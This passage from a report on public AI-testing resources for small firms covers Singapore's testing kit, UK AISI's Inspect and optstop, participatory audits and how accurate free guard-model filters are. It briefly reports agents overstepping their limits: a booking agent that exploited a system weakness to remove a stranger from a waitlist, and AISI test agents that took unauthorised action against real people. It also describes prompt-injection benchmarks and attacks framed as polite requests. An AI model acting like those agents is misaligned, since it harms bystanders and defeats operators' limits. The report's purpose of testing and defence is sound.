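IMDA advises retesting on a schedule with a smaller set of tests, and repeating the original tests after a big change such as a new model. If patients start asking about something the clinic hadn't thought of, the clinic should add those questions to its tests.

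Software can combine ten requests with ten attack techniques to make the 100 attempts, but someone has to write the other 230 prompts and decide what counts as a good answer to each. At five minutes per prompt, that takes about 19 hours. Grading the answers with a small AI model costs about 10 cents, based on the price per check in the previous section.

### The software and its missing tests

Project Moonshot is the open-source program that runs the kit's tests, much as Inspect does for the UK's AISI. IMDA launched it, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, develops it. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to use it. The user connects the product through an API, picks a set of tests such as "Data Disclosure" and chooses how many prompts to run. Moonshot sends the prompts and collects the answers. In the guide's example, a second model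 judges the answers, and the user has to supply a paid API key for it. Moonshot then produces a grade from A to E and a file with every prompt, answer and judgement.

The file is much more useful to the clinic than the grade. The clinic can't tell from an A whether the few failures were leaks or clumsy refusals, and a general data test doesn't account for what its appointment records look like. IMDA also advises having people check a sample of the judge's decisions, since a product sometimes scores badly only because the judge was faulty.

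IMDA picked ten benchmarks as recommended starting points, but most of them were not ready when version 1.0 came out.

| State in January 2026 | Benchmark | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Available in Moonshot | AILuminate safety benchmark | Harmful content, from a Western point of view |
| Available in Moonshot | CyberSecEval 4 | Prompt injection |
| Available on GitHub | BIPIA | Instructions hidden in documents and web pages |
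| On request | PINT | Whether filters detect prompt injection |
| In development at IMDA | Three Singapore benchmarks | General facts, law, undesirable content |
| In development at IMDA | Two Southeast Asian benchmarks | General facts, undesirable content |
| In development at MLCommons, an industry consortium | AILuminate jailbreak benchmark | Attacks that try to get harmful content |

Of the two benchmarks in Moonshot, only AILuminate is close to ready-made for testing a finished product. Moonshot includes nine of the twelve harm categories in AILuminate's public set, which has 100 prompts per category. CyberSecEval works by altering the system prompt, so IMDA says it is better suited to testing models and can't test a whole application as it stands. There is no recommended benchmark for bias or data leakage, because those tests depend too much on what decisions the product makes and what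 data it holds.

IMDA promised the three Singapore benchmarks by 2026 and the Southeast Asian ones gradually from 2026. It is unclear how many it has released. In the meantime, it points companies to substitutes such as RabakBench, which tests harmful content in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. For the homework company, the most useful item in the kit may be MinorBench, an open set of unsafe or unsuitable questions that children might ask, particularly in schools. It partly fills the gap in child safety tests that the Columbia convening found in 2024.

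Moonshot's following looked modest in early 2026. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub had 308 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Stars are a poor measure of how many people use a project, though.

### How much work testing took in the pilot

The best evidence on labour comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications served ten industries. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and most had a person in the loop.

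Many of the tests took the organisation and its tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. At $100 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $5,000 to $10,000, more than 100 times the price of the four automated medical tests in the previous section. Computing costs don't seem to have been significant, based on what participants shared.

Testers spent so much time deciding what to test that they had little left for running tests, and most used only a few hundred cases. "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part," said Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS. At Changi General Hospital, for example, the software being tested summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up checks for patients. An ordinary quality score gives each fact in a summary the same weight, but a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of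 polyps wrong may be worthless. The tester therefore also compared the key facts with a medical expert's version, and the recommendation with the standard guideline. Ordinary code could do both comparisons, but only after an expert had supplied the right answers.

The other big obstacle was finding the right test data, which 13 of the 17 pairs called a major challenge. Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check public-facing products for harmful content. The Singapore AI Safety Institute similarly writes in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* that standard benchmarks can be a starting point but often aren't enough for a whole system.

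The pilot isn't a fair sample of small companies, since it included a bank, an airport and a hospital, all with complicated products and specialist help. The clinic's chatbot is simpler and should need fewer hours, but without a tester the clinic's own staff would have to learn the method first. Fifty hours seems a reasonable guess for a small company's first serious round of testing. With the kit, the company doesn't have to invent the method, which could easily have taken longer than the testing itself. The clinic would still need most of those 50 hours, because only it knows its fasting rules.

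### Finding a tester, and paying for one

A company that doesn't want to test alone can apply to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which launched in July 2025, after the pilot. Under the terms in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, guidance and introductions to testing firms are free. The testing firm may charge for its work, particularly if it has already done one free test in the programme. In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation were still working towards paying part of the fee, with a preference for testing done in Singapore. The company and the tester agree on terms themselves and have three months to finish the tests and a case study for publication.

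Two conditions limit what the sandbox can do for small companies. The product must be in use or about to be, which is reasonable. It must also add something new to what IMDA and the foundation already know, such as an untested industry or type of risk. A clinic with an ordinary booking chatbot might well not qualify, and most small companies are likely to have ordinary chatbots. The sandbox is better suited to its other purpose of collecting material for future testing standards. It isn't a regulatory sandbox like those in EU law, and no regulator approves the product at the end.

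Companies also need to know which testers are good. Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung said in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may only run open-source benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's product. He said this is a useful start, "but it is not enough". Leung sells more thorough tests, but the pilot's experience with benchmarks supports his view.

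To address this, the foundation launched the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October 2026. The first accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, as reported in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The foundation checks a firm's technical skill against guidelines such as the starter kit, and also checks its finances, track record and capacity to do the work. Accreditation lasts a year. It covers only particular kinds of test, so a clinic would have to check that a firm's accreditation includes data leakage.

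AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested product is safe, and that a test doesn't cover later changes. Testing firms pay no fee to join, so they have no joining fee to pass on to clients, but the scheme doesn't cap their prices or help clients pay them. Accreditation gives a small company a shorter list of firms to call, but it may not lower the price they quote.

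### What the kit leaves to the company

Version 1.0 was written for products that produce text, and its makers left agents for later. If the clinic let its chatbot move appointments, the chatbot could cancel the wrong person's visit and still give a polite, correct answer. A test that checks only the answer would miss the mistake. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes a similar case in Australia, where an agent that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist.

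IMDA published a second starter kit, for agents, on the same day as the accreditation scheme. Testers using it examine the agent's final result, as well as which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it kept to its permissions. The clinic would need logs of every step the agent took and someone able to read them.

Neither kit protects anyone by itself. If the clinic's tests show that its chatbot produces harmful text, the clinic still has to find a filter, adjust it and pay to run it. The tests cover the finished application, not the base model. They can show that the clinic's chatbot refuses a set of questions about weapons, but not what the model learned in pretraining or what someone could get from it after downloading the weights and removing its refusals. A startup that trains its own model, or releases a modified one, needs other tests for that.

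A company can also set its pass marks too low or skip a hard gate without anyone stopping it. IMDA asks for evidence and a written record when a company changes a mark after testing, but it doesn't inspect the records of a company that uses the kit on its own. Case studies from the sandbox describe the methods, while the results stay between the company and its tester. This confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, though it also means outsiders can't tell how many products failed their first test or how many companies fixed the problems they found.

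## What do other public institutes provide, and whom does it reach?

IMDA wrote its starter kit for companies that have a product to test, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect to meet its own needs. AISI uses the program for many of its tests of the most capable models, and released it as free software in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) lists start-ups first among the intended users. Any startup can install Inspect with one command, but will need a programmer to do much more with it.

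### How Inspect runs a test

Inspect is a Python library. According to AISI's *Inspect* guide, a test has three main parts. The dataset is usually a table with one column for the prompt and one for the target, which is either the right answer or grading instructions. The solver turns the prompt into an answer through a series of steps. The simplest solver sends the prompt to a model and collects the reply, while others add instructions, hold a conversation or run an agent. The scorer compares the answer with the target by matching text or having another model judge it.

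AISI's introductory example tests whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. In one item, Noah leaves a patio and Hannah then moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry. When asked where Hannah will look for the sweater, the model should answer "pantry". The program tells the model to reason step by step, answer and then criticise its answer. A model then scores the response, because the answers tend to be wordy. The program is under 20 lines long, but each question takes at least three model calls, and the tester pays for all of them.

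The clinic from the previous section could put its 330 prompts into the same form. "When do you open on Saturday?" has a short target that text matching can check, while a request for medical advice needs a judge to decide whether the chatbot passed the patient to staff. The solver is harder, because the simplest one would test the bare model without the clinic's system prompt, leaflets and access to appointment records. The clinic's faults were in those parts, so someone has to write a solver that sends each prompt to the finished chatbot.

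Tests of agents usually also need a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's commands run. If the agent deletes files there, the company's real files are safe. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains how to set one up with Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers. Inspect's automatic configuration cuts the container off from the network. A team's own configuration replaces the automatic one entirely, so the container can reach the internet unless the team adds the restriction back. Code in the team's own tools runs outside the sandbox, except for commands it explicitly sends there. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to work, but the team has to install security updates.

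A team that doesn't want to run Docker can use Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* to rent sandboxes from a cloud provider, but the team needs an account with that provider.

Even specialists have had accidents while testing agents. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. A clinic's booking agent is much less dangerous, but it could cancel real appointments if the clinic tests it on the live calendar, so the clinic also has to build a fake calendar with invented patients.

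### Ready-made tests and the Engineering Playbook

Companies can use Inspect Evals, a free collection of benchmarks that already work with Inspect, instead of writing every test themselves. In *Announcing Inspect Evals* (November 2024), Allaire explained that the collection was created because organisations had been keeping their own versions of the same benchmarks, so they duplicated each other's work and nobody checked it. The collection began with dozens of tests and had more than 200 by June 2026, on subjects such as coding, general knowledge, cybersecurity and safeguards. Each test can be run with a single command.

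Hardware is not a major obstacle. *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), from Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now maintains the collection, recommends 100 gigabytes of free disk space. Most of the tests need only half a gigabyte of free memory, though a few need up to 32 gigabytes.

Inspect Evals is probably most useful to a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model. The company can run the same refusal test before and after fine-tuning, on its own computer if it likes. A company that calls a large provider's model through an API will learn less, because the collection includes most of the benchmarks that leading developers already commonly report.

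In June 2026 AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods around its tests. It has five layers:

- Evaluate covers the tests themselves.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect covers the link to model providers, including records of calls and control of costs.
- Run covers the researcher's machine, data and computing.
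- Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

AISI wrote the playbook for anyone from a single researcher to an organisation that wants to build "their own AISI", and readers can use only the parts they need. A startup might well want the Connect part, since a faulty test can run up a large bill overnight, but it will almost certainly never need Scale.

The users that AISI names are mostly specialists. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. But Apollo already had staff who could write such software. A company that had never planned to do any testing would have to assign someone to the work before Inspect could save it time.

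### When to stop a test

Testers who run each task several times usually decide in advance how many runs to do. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a free add-on to Inspect that ends a test once further runs would add little information.

Suppose a company tests an agent on 200 tasks, ten times each, at $2 per attempt. The full test takes 2,000 attempts and costs $4,000. If the attempts are independent, the 97% interval around the measured success rate has a width of roughly

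width = 4.34 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts so far. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the interval is 5 percentage points wide after about 360 attempts, which cost $720. The other 1,640 attempts would cost $3,280 and only narrow the interval to about 2 points. If the company just wants to know whether the agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, it can stop at 360. An agent that succeeds half the time needs nearly 1,900 attempts for the same precision, so stopping early saves very little.

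The real program uses a more elaborate statistical model that allows for some tasks being harder than others. It stops when the interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking, and otherwise runs the full test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested it in nine settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each. Pilditch ran every attempt, then compared the full score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, and the two scores differed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail tests, it would have saved 59% to 84% of the attempts, which would take $2,360 to $3,360 off the $4,000 bill.

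All nine settings used about 200 tasks and ten repeats, and a smaller test leaves less to save. The clinic asks each of its 330 questions once, for a tiny fraction of a dollar, so it should run them all.

Stopping a test early is also risky for a company looking for rare failures. In one of Pilditch's settings, the test would have ended after 54 attempts, leaving at least 146 of the 200 tasks untested. The average score was still accurate. But in the clinic example, one wrong answer about fasting was enough to fail a hard gate, and a shortened test could easily have missed it.

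optstop has a safeguard for rare events, though a company can accidentally disable it by the way it scores its test. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program treats the interval as five times wider than it is and so collects more data. AISI had rare successes in mind, such as a model that occasionally manages a dangerous task. Suppose a chatbot leaks a record once in 200 attempts. If the company scores a safe answer as a success, the success rate is 99.5% and the safeguard never switches on. It has to score the leak as the success.

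### Whom AISI's specialists help

AISI can share its software with any number of companies, but it has a limited number of specialists, and its published partnerships suggest that they mostly work with the largest developers. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team of experts who look for vulnerabilities in leading AI systems and help strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the team deep access to their models, including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. Google DeepMind extended its agreement with AISI in December 2025. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, published in May 2026, covers tests of high-risk abilities and of the safeguards against them.

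ElevenLabs, a London company that makes AI voices, is much smaller than Microsoft, but its three-year agreement with the government, made in 2026, mostly has the company helping the government. ElevenLabs gives the government access to its voice models, which researchers will use to study whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, and whether people reveal more when they believe they are talking to a person. ElevenLabs already had its own safeguards, such as identity checks for voice cloning and a tool that recognises the company's own audio.

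AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* also mentions shared work on mitigations and best practices, so the company may get some safety advice in return. Other companies could benefit if the researchers publish their results. For example, if callers turn out to reveal more to a voice they think is human, a five-person company selling an AI receptionist would have a good reason to make it introduce itself as an AI, which costs nothing. But AISI chose a leading voice company as a research partner, and a struggling startup shouldn't expect the same attention.

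AISI's post on technical best practice, published on 12 October 2026, is also aimed at organisations that develop the most advanced AI. In it, AISI promises its view of the challenges they face and the practices they need most urgently, and says how it will work "with industry and others" to develop those practices. The "others" might include small companies, but the promise isn't addressed to them.

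### The United States and other countries

Small companies in the US can get written advice on AI agents. On 16 October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents. NIST contributed through its AI centre, CAISSI, apparently the new name for CAISI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though organisations that deploy agents can use them too.

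Some of the advice suits a company of any size, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, letting it connect only to approved addresses, and making sure the operator can stop it quickly. The clinic's repair limited access in this way by letting the chatbot open only the logged-in patient's record. Other recommendations, such as drills and independent external auditors, would strain a small company's budget.

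The practices centre on "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and that breaks its operator's limits. The gym-booking agent that removed a stranger from a waitlist fits this definition fairly well. Hipako's weakness falls outside it because the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. A startup that worries mainly about prompt injection therefore still needs ordinary security advice.

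The US centre also works with large companies. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's work with the centre on developing testing methods, datasets and workflows. Small companies could use such material if the partners published it.

National institutes also cooperate. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and an international network of such institutes met in Seoul in 2026 to work on best practice in testing. Agreements like these may eventually lead to common tests, so that a startup selling in several countries wouldn't have to repeat its tests for each one. The institutes in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India may well have their own programmes for small companies, so what is true of Britain, Singapore and the US may not hold everywhere.

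### An audit by patients and staff

Britain has also funded a tool that people can use without a programmer. Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) is a project of seven UK universities, funded with £3.5 million from the research programme Responsible AI UK. University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) announced the project's first public product, a free, open-source workbench for auditing AI applications.

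An audit has four stages. The organisation describes its AI system in plain language, then invites people who use the system or are affected by its decisions to take part. Those people identify possible benefits and harms, choose ways to measure them, and each pass or fail the system on their own criteria. The organisation then collects the results and makes a plan.

A receptionist at the clinic might check whether the chatbot passes on urgent messages, and a patient with limited English might check whether it understands short, misspelt questions. The clinic's 330 prompts included neither test. A company can also audit a product before buying it, which is cheaper than finding out afterwards that it doesn't work for half the customers.

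The audit mostly takes people's time. If eight participants spend three hours each, that is 24 hours in total, about half the time a first round of ordinary testing might take. Organising the audit and acting on its results take additional time. If six participants pass the chatbot and two fail it, the clinic still has to decide what to do.

The project developed the tool with partners in health and cultural heritage, including Public Health Scotland and the National Library of Scotland. These are large public bodies, so it is hard to know how well the method would work in a ten-person company. When the tool came out in February 2026, the team was still developing training and support for certification. Patients are unlikely to discover a hidden-instruction attack, so the audit can't replace a security test.

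### Do public bodies help companies measure risk or reduce it?

Mostly they help companies measure it, at least in Britain, Singapore and the US.

| Kind of help | Public offers | Use to a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Singapore's starter kits, AISI's Engineering Playbook, the US practices for agents, PHAWM's framework | Plan tests and audits; limit what an agent can do |
| Testing software | Inspect, Inspect Evals, optstop, Moonshot, PHAWM's workbench | Find faults before customers do |
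| Protective software | Inspect's sandboxes | Keep a test from damaging its own systems |
| Money | AISI's research grants | Little, unless it does safety research |
| Expert time | AISI's partnerships, Singapore's assurance sandbox | Free guidance in Singapore, if the product is unusual enough |

The table lists almost no protective software, and none of the software it does list filters customers' messages or the product's replies. A sandbox protects the company during a test, but it doesn't stop a homework chatbot from sending a pupil sexual text. The guidance does more to reduce risk than the software does, especially the American advice on limiting access.

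The public money goes to research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts funding for AISI's Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems act as intended, at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That £27 million would pay for 5,400 products to be tested at £5,000 each. The comparison only shows the scale of the trade-off, because spending the money on tests would leave none of it for research on keeping more capable systems under control.

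There is a good case for putting measurement first. A company that doesn't know where its product fails may buy the wrong safeguard, as the clinic would have if it had bought a filter for swear words. One set of tests can serve products with very different rules, whereas a filter has to reflect someone's view of what to block. Many people would be uneasy if a government-supplied filter ended up in thousands of products. An attacker who learned to beat it could use the same trick on all of them.

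Testing helps only if the company acts on the results. A startup that has 50 hours for safety and uses them all on testing will have no time to fix the faults it finds. The companies with the weakest safeguards may never test at all. If a hosting service switched on a basic filter by default, it would protect those companies' users too, because the filter would stay on unless the company turned it off.

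The balance should probably shift somewhat toward protection. Public bodies could do this without writing filters, by attaching a standard repair to each test. A company whose chatbot leaks records would then get both its score and a working example of how to restrict access. This would cost little, because the people who write a test usually know what makes a product fail it.

### Should scarce experts go to the most capable models?

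AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute exists to inform governments about the most advanced AI, so it makes sense that it assigns its specialists to those systems. New dangerous abilities usually appear first in the strongest models, and outsiders can't examine those models' safeguards properly without the developer's cooperation. A fix to a hosted model also reaches every company that uses it. If twenty specialists each visited companies one at a time, spending two weeks at each, they would reach only about 500 a year in total and have no time for other work.

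The argument is weaker for faults that small companies create themselves, such as those in Hipako's chat window and FoloToy's teddy bear. But a small company that adapts an open-weight model for biologists could deserve a specialist's time, even if it has few customers. AISI studies safeguards for open-weight biological models, including data filtering.

Access to the strongest models is not guaranteed either. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a British minister confirmed in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements. A month earlier, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The minister was confident that testing would continue, but Britain can still lose access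 to American models, a risk it doesn't face with British startups.

Most specialists are therefore still best assigned to the most capable models, with a few reserved for small companies whose products could do unusual damage. An ordinary homework chatbot or booking assistant needs a competent person for a day or two to connect the tests, read the failures and say which to fix first. Singapore's sandbox comes closest to offering that help, for products that meet its conditions.

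## Which ready-made filters can a small company use, and how good are they?

If tests show that the homework company's chatbot sometimes sends pupils sexual text, the company needs a filter and can get one free. Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral have released filters, called guard models, that anyone can download. Some large companies also run free checking services, and the nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) distributes software for handling the messages that filters flag. The free filters vary widely in quality, and even a very good one raises far more false alarms than most people expect.

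### How a filter fits around a model

Suppose a pupil asks the homework chatbot how to make a smoke bomb. Before the main model receives the message, the company's software sends it to the guard model, which returns a score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is roughly the estimated probability that the message breaks a rule.

The company has set two thresholds. The software blocks any message that scores above 0.9 and shows a refusal. It lets messages between 0.5 and 0.9 through but flags them for a person to review later. Messages below 0.5 pass without a flag. The smoke bomb question scored 0.72, so the software flags it and lets it through, and the main model answers it.

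The software then sends the question and the answer to the guard model together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. If the answer is a recipe, the second score might be 0.96, and the pupil sees a refusal instead of the answer.

Lowering a threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. The homework company might reasonably block sexual content at 0.3 and rudeness only at 0.95, since a missed insult does little damage. It can set these thresholds only if the filter returns a score. Some filters return just "safe" or "unsafe", so the company must accept the balance the maker chose.

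### Fixed categories or a written policy

Older guard models have their rules built in. The maker collects thousands of examples, labels each one safe or unsafe, and trains a classifier on them. According to OpenAI, the classifier is never given the policy behind the labels and learns it only indirectly, from what the unsafe examples have in common. These models are fast and cheap to run, but a company that downloads one also gets its maker's idea of what is harmful, and changing a rule means retraining the model.

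OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input. The homework company could write that a chatbot may explain why explosives release energy but may not give quantities or assembly steps. The model receives this policy with each pupil's message and returns a decision, along with its reasoning about how the rule applies. If teachers complain that the filter blocks lessons on the First World War, the company can edit a sentence, and the new rule applies to the next message.

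The model comes without a default policy (*AprielGuard*, 2025), so the company has to write or borrow one. The model's written reasoning helps the company find which sentence of the policy caused a mistake. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy, so it doesn't prove why the model made a decision.

OpenAI tested the model by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger version, with 120 billion parameters, scored 46.3%, and the smaller one, with 20 billion, scored 43.6%. These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44% of the time. The smaller version did as well as the larger one on two simpler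 tests, so a small company loses little accuracy by choosing it.

Long policies are a bigger problem. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations. The models had to list every rule that each conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. The middle level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the rules through invented concepts.

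| Share of conversations with every broken rule correctly identified | Separate rules | With exceptions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

A filter needs to find only one broken rule to block a message, but the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is still a good reason to keep exceptions out of the policy or to check one rule at a time. For the one-rule test, the researchers had worked out which parts of the policy belonged together, which a company would have to do itself. At the price given earlier, making sixteen calls per request instead of one would raise the bill for a million requests from $210 to as much as $3,400. Zhang and colleagues also found that models matched keywords without checking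 who was speaking, and could treat a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own.

With simpler instructions the same model can do very well. In the test setting of *CourtGuard* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard-20b judged 91.9% of cases correctly.

### The main free options

The models in this table are free to download. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell products with them.

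| Guard model | Maintained by | Licence | Size in parameters | Rules | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Meta | Meta's own, with conditions | 1 to 12 billion | Fixed categories | Several |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | 0.6 to 8 billion | Fixed categories | Many |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | 20 or 120 billion | Written policy | Many, but weaker in African languages |
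| Shieldstral | Mistral | Apache 2.0 | 3 billion | One written question at a time | Mistral is still extending coverage |

Shieldstral, the newest of these, handles both text and images. The company asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor, and the model returns the probability of "yes". According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it matches guard models up to seven times its size. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, attribute its performance partly to training on deliberately similar examples that break different policies.

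However, checking a message against several rules takes several questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) needed ten calls per post to apply one ten-category policy to posts from the social network Bluesky. A small company should therefore compare filters by the cost of checking a whole message, not the cost of one call. Another option, CoPE-B-A4B from Zentropi, accepts long written policies for text and costs little to run, according to ROOST (2026). It also has the Apache 2.0 licence.

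Both Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard run on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary gaming computer may have. Renting such a card all year costs about $4,400, assuming a rate of 50 cents an hour. That is cheaper than paying a host to run gpt-oss-safeguard only above roughly 20 million requests a year. A company with fewer requests might still run its own filter to keep customers' messages private.

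A free moderation interface is simpler because there is no model to install. The company sends text to OpenAI's Moderation API and gets back a judgement on fixed categories. Mistral offers a similar service, which companies can use with other developers' models. The drawbacks are that users' messages go to another company and that the provider sets the rules.

The simplest option is the filter that often comes with a model accessed through an API. It protects even a company that adds no safeguards of its own, but it enforces the provider's general rules, and those didn't stop FoloToy's bear. Built-in filters can also be hard to adjust. François and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Azure interface didn't give developers the probability scores they needed to measure a filter's performance at different thresholds.

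The homework company could sensibly start by leaving the provider's filter on, adding a free moderation interface, and using a model that applies a written policy for the few rules specific to a school.

### How accurate are they?

Makers of guard models run most of the comparisons, so their own product usually comes out near the top. Their figures for other products are more useful. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) ran 15 guard models through one benchmark. The table shows results for four of those models on one of the benchmark's prompt sets, along with the typical delay per check on the testers' hardware.

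| Guard model | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 32% | 9% | 21 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 43% | 2% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 38% | 7% | 86 ms |
| Nvidia's Nemotron guard, 8 billion | 26% | 4% | 243 ms |

A larger model isn't reliably better. Another comparison, *RealGuard* (2026), uses F1, which combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Llama Guard 4 scored 66% at judging requests. The smallest Qwen3Guard has a twentieth as many parameters but scored 74% or 81%, depending on how the testers counted borderline cases. Llama Guard is probably the best-known filter, but on these results a company should consider other filters first.

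The most useful independent test is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young, who does not make guard models, gave ten free ones 1,445 English prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new.

| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
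| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

One explanation is that the public prompts, or similar ones, were in the models' training data. Another is that the new prompts were harder. Many were polite requests framed as research or office work, such as a supposed vendor asking how to access a vendor database. Honest vendors ask that too, and a business chatbot that refused them all would be useless, so some of the "errors" are debatable. The new set is also small, but its margin of error of about 8 points is far too small to explain a fall of 57 points. A company can therefore learn very little from a published score about how a filter will handle attacks its maker hadn't seen.

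Young also found that 13.6% of Nemotron's responses and 11.1% of the older Granite Guardian's answered the harmful request instead of judging it. A company can protect against this cheaply by having its software accept only the expected labels, treat any other output as a flag, and never show the guard model's text to a user.

### Other languages and unfamiliar rules

A filter that scores well in English can be weak in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes this to training that never had the model practise judging content in those languages. In *CultureGuard* (2025), a guard model trained on English data scored 64% on prompts across several languages, while the same underlying model with multilingual training scored 85%. In the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* test, Llama Guard 4 caught 66% of prompt injections in English and 53% in Russian, while Nemotron did about equally well in both.

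The gaps are wider in languages with less training data. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) started with questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. They used AI models to turn these into policies and conversations, machine-translated both into ten African languages, and discarded poor translations. Each guard model had to tell whether the chatbot in the conversation had broken the policy.

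| F1 score | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95% | 81% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64% | 30% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| Qwen 8B, a general-purpose model | 98% | 69% | 72% |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard did poorly even in English because the test used local policies, while these models apply their own categories. That makes the test a slightly unfair measure of how well they filter ordinary harms, but it does show how they perform when a company's rules differ from the maker's. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better with an English policy, so a company in Nairobi should probably write its rules in English even if its customers write in Swahili. In English, a small general-purpose model did as well as any guard model,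 so a company already paying for such a model may not need a separate guard model.

Images are even harder to filter. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested whether filters could apply changing rules to images. Llama Guard 4 was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, while GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, was right 68% of the time.

One reason scores for policy-reading models are hard to interpret, according to Ponak in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, is that a model can do well on a benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to agree with the tester's rules, then fail when a company's rules differ. The homework company can check for this by writing a few unusual but harmless rules, such as a ban on giving final answers to algebra problems, and seeing whether the filter enforces them.

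### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the homework company is lucky and finds a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and flags only 1% of harmless ones. The company handles one million requests a year, of which 0.1% are harmful.

- Harmful requests: 1,000, of which the filter catches 950 and misses 50.
- Harmless requests: 999,000, of which the filter flags 9,990.
- Total flags: 950 + 9,990 = 10,940.

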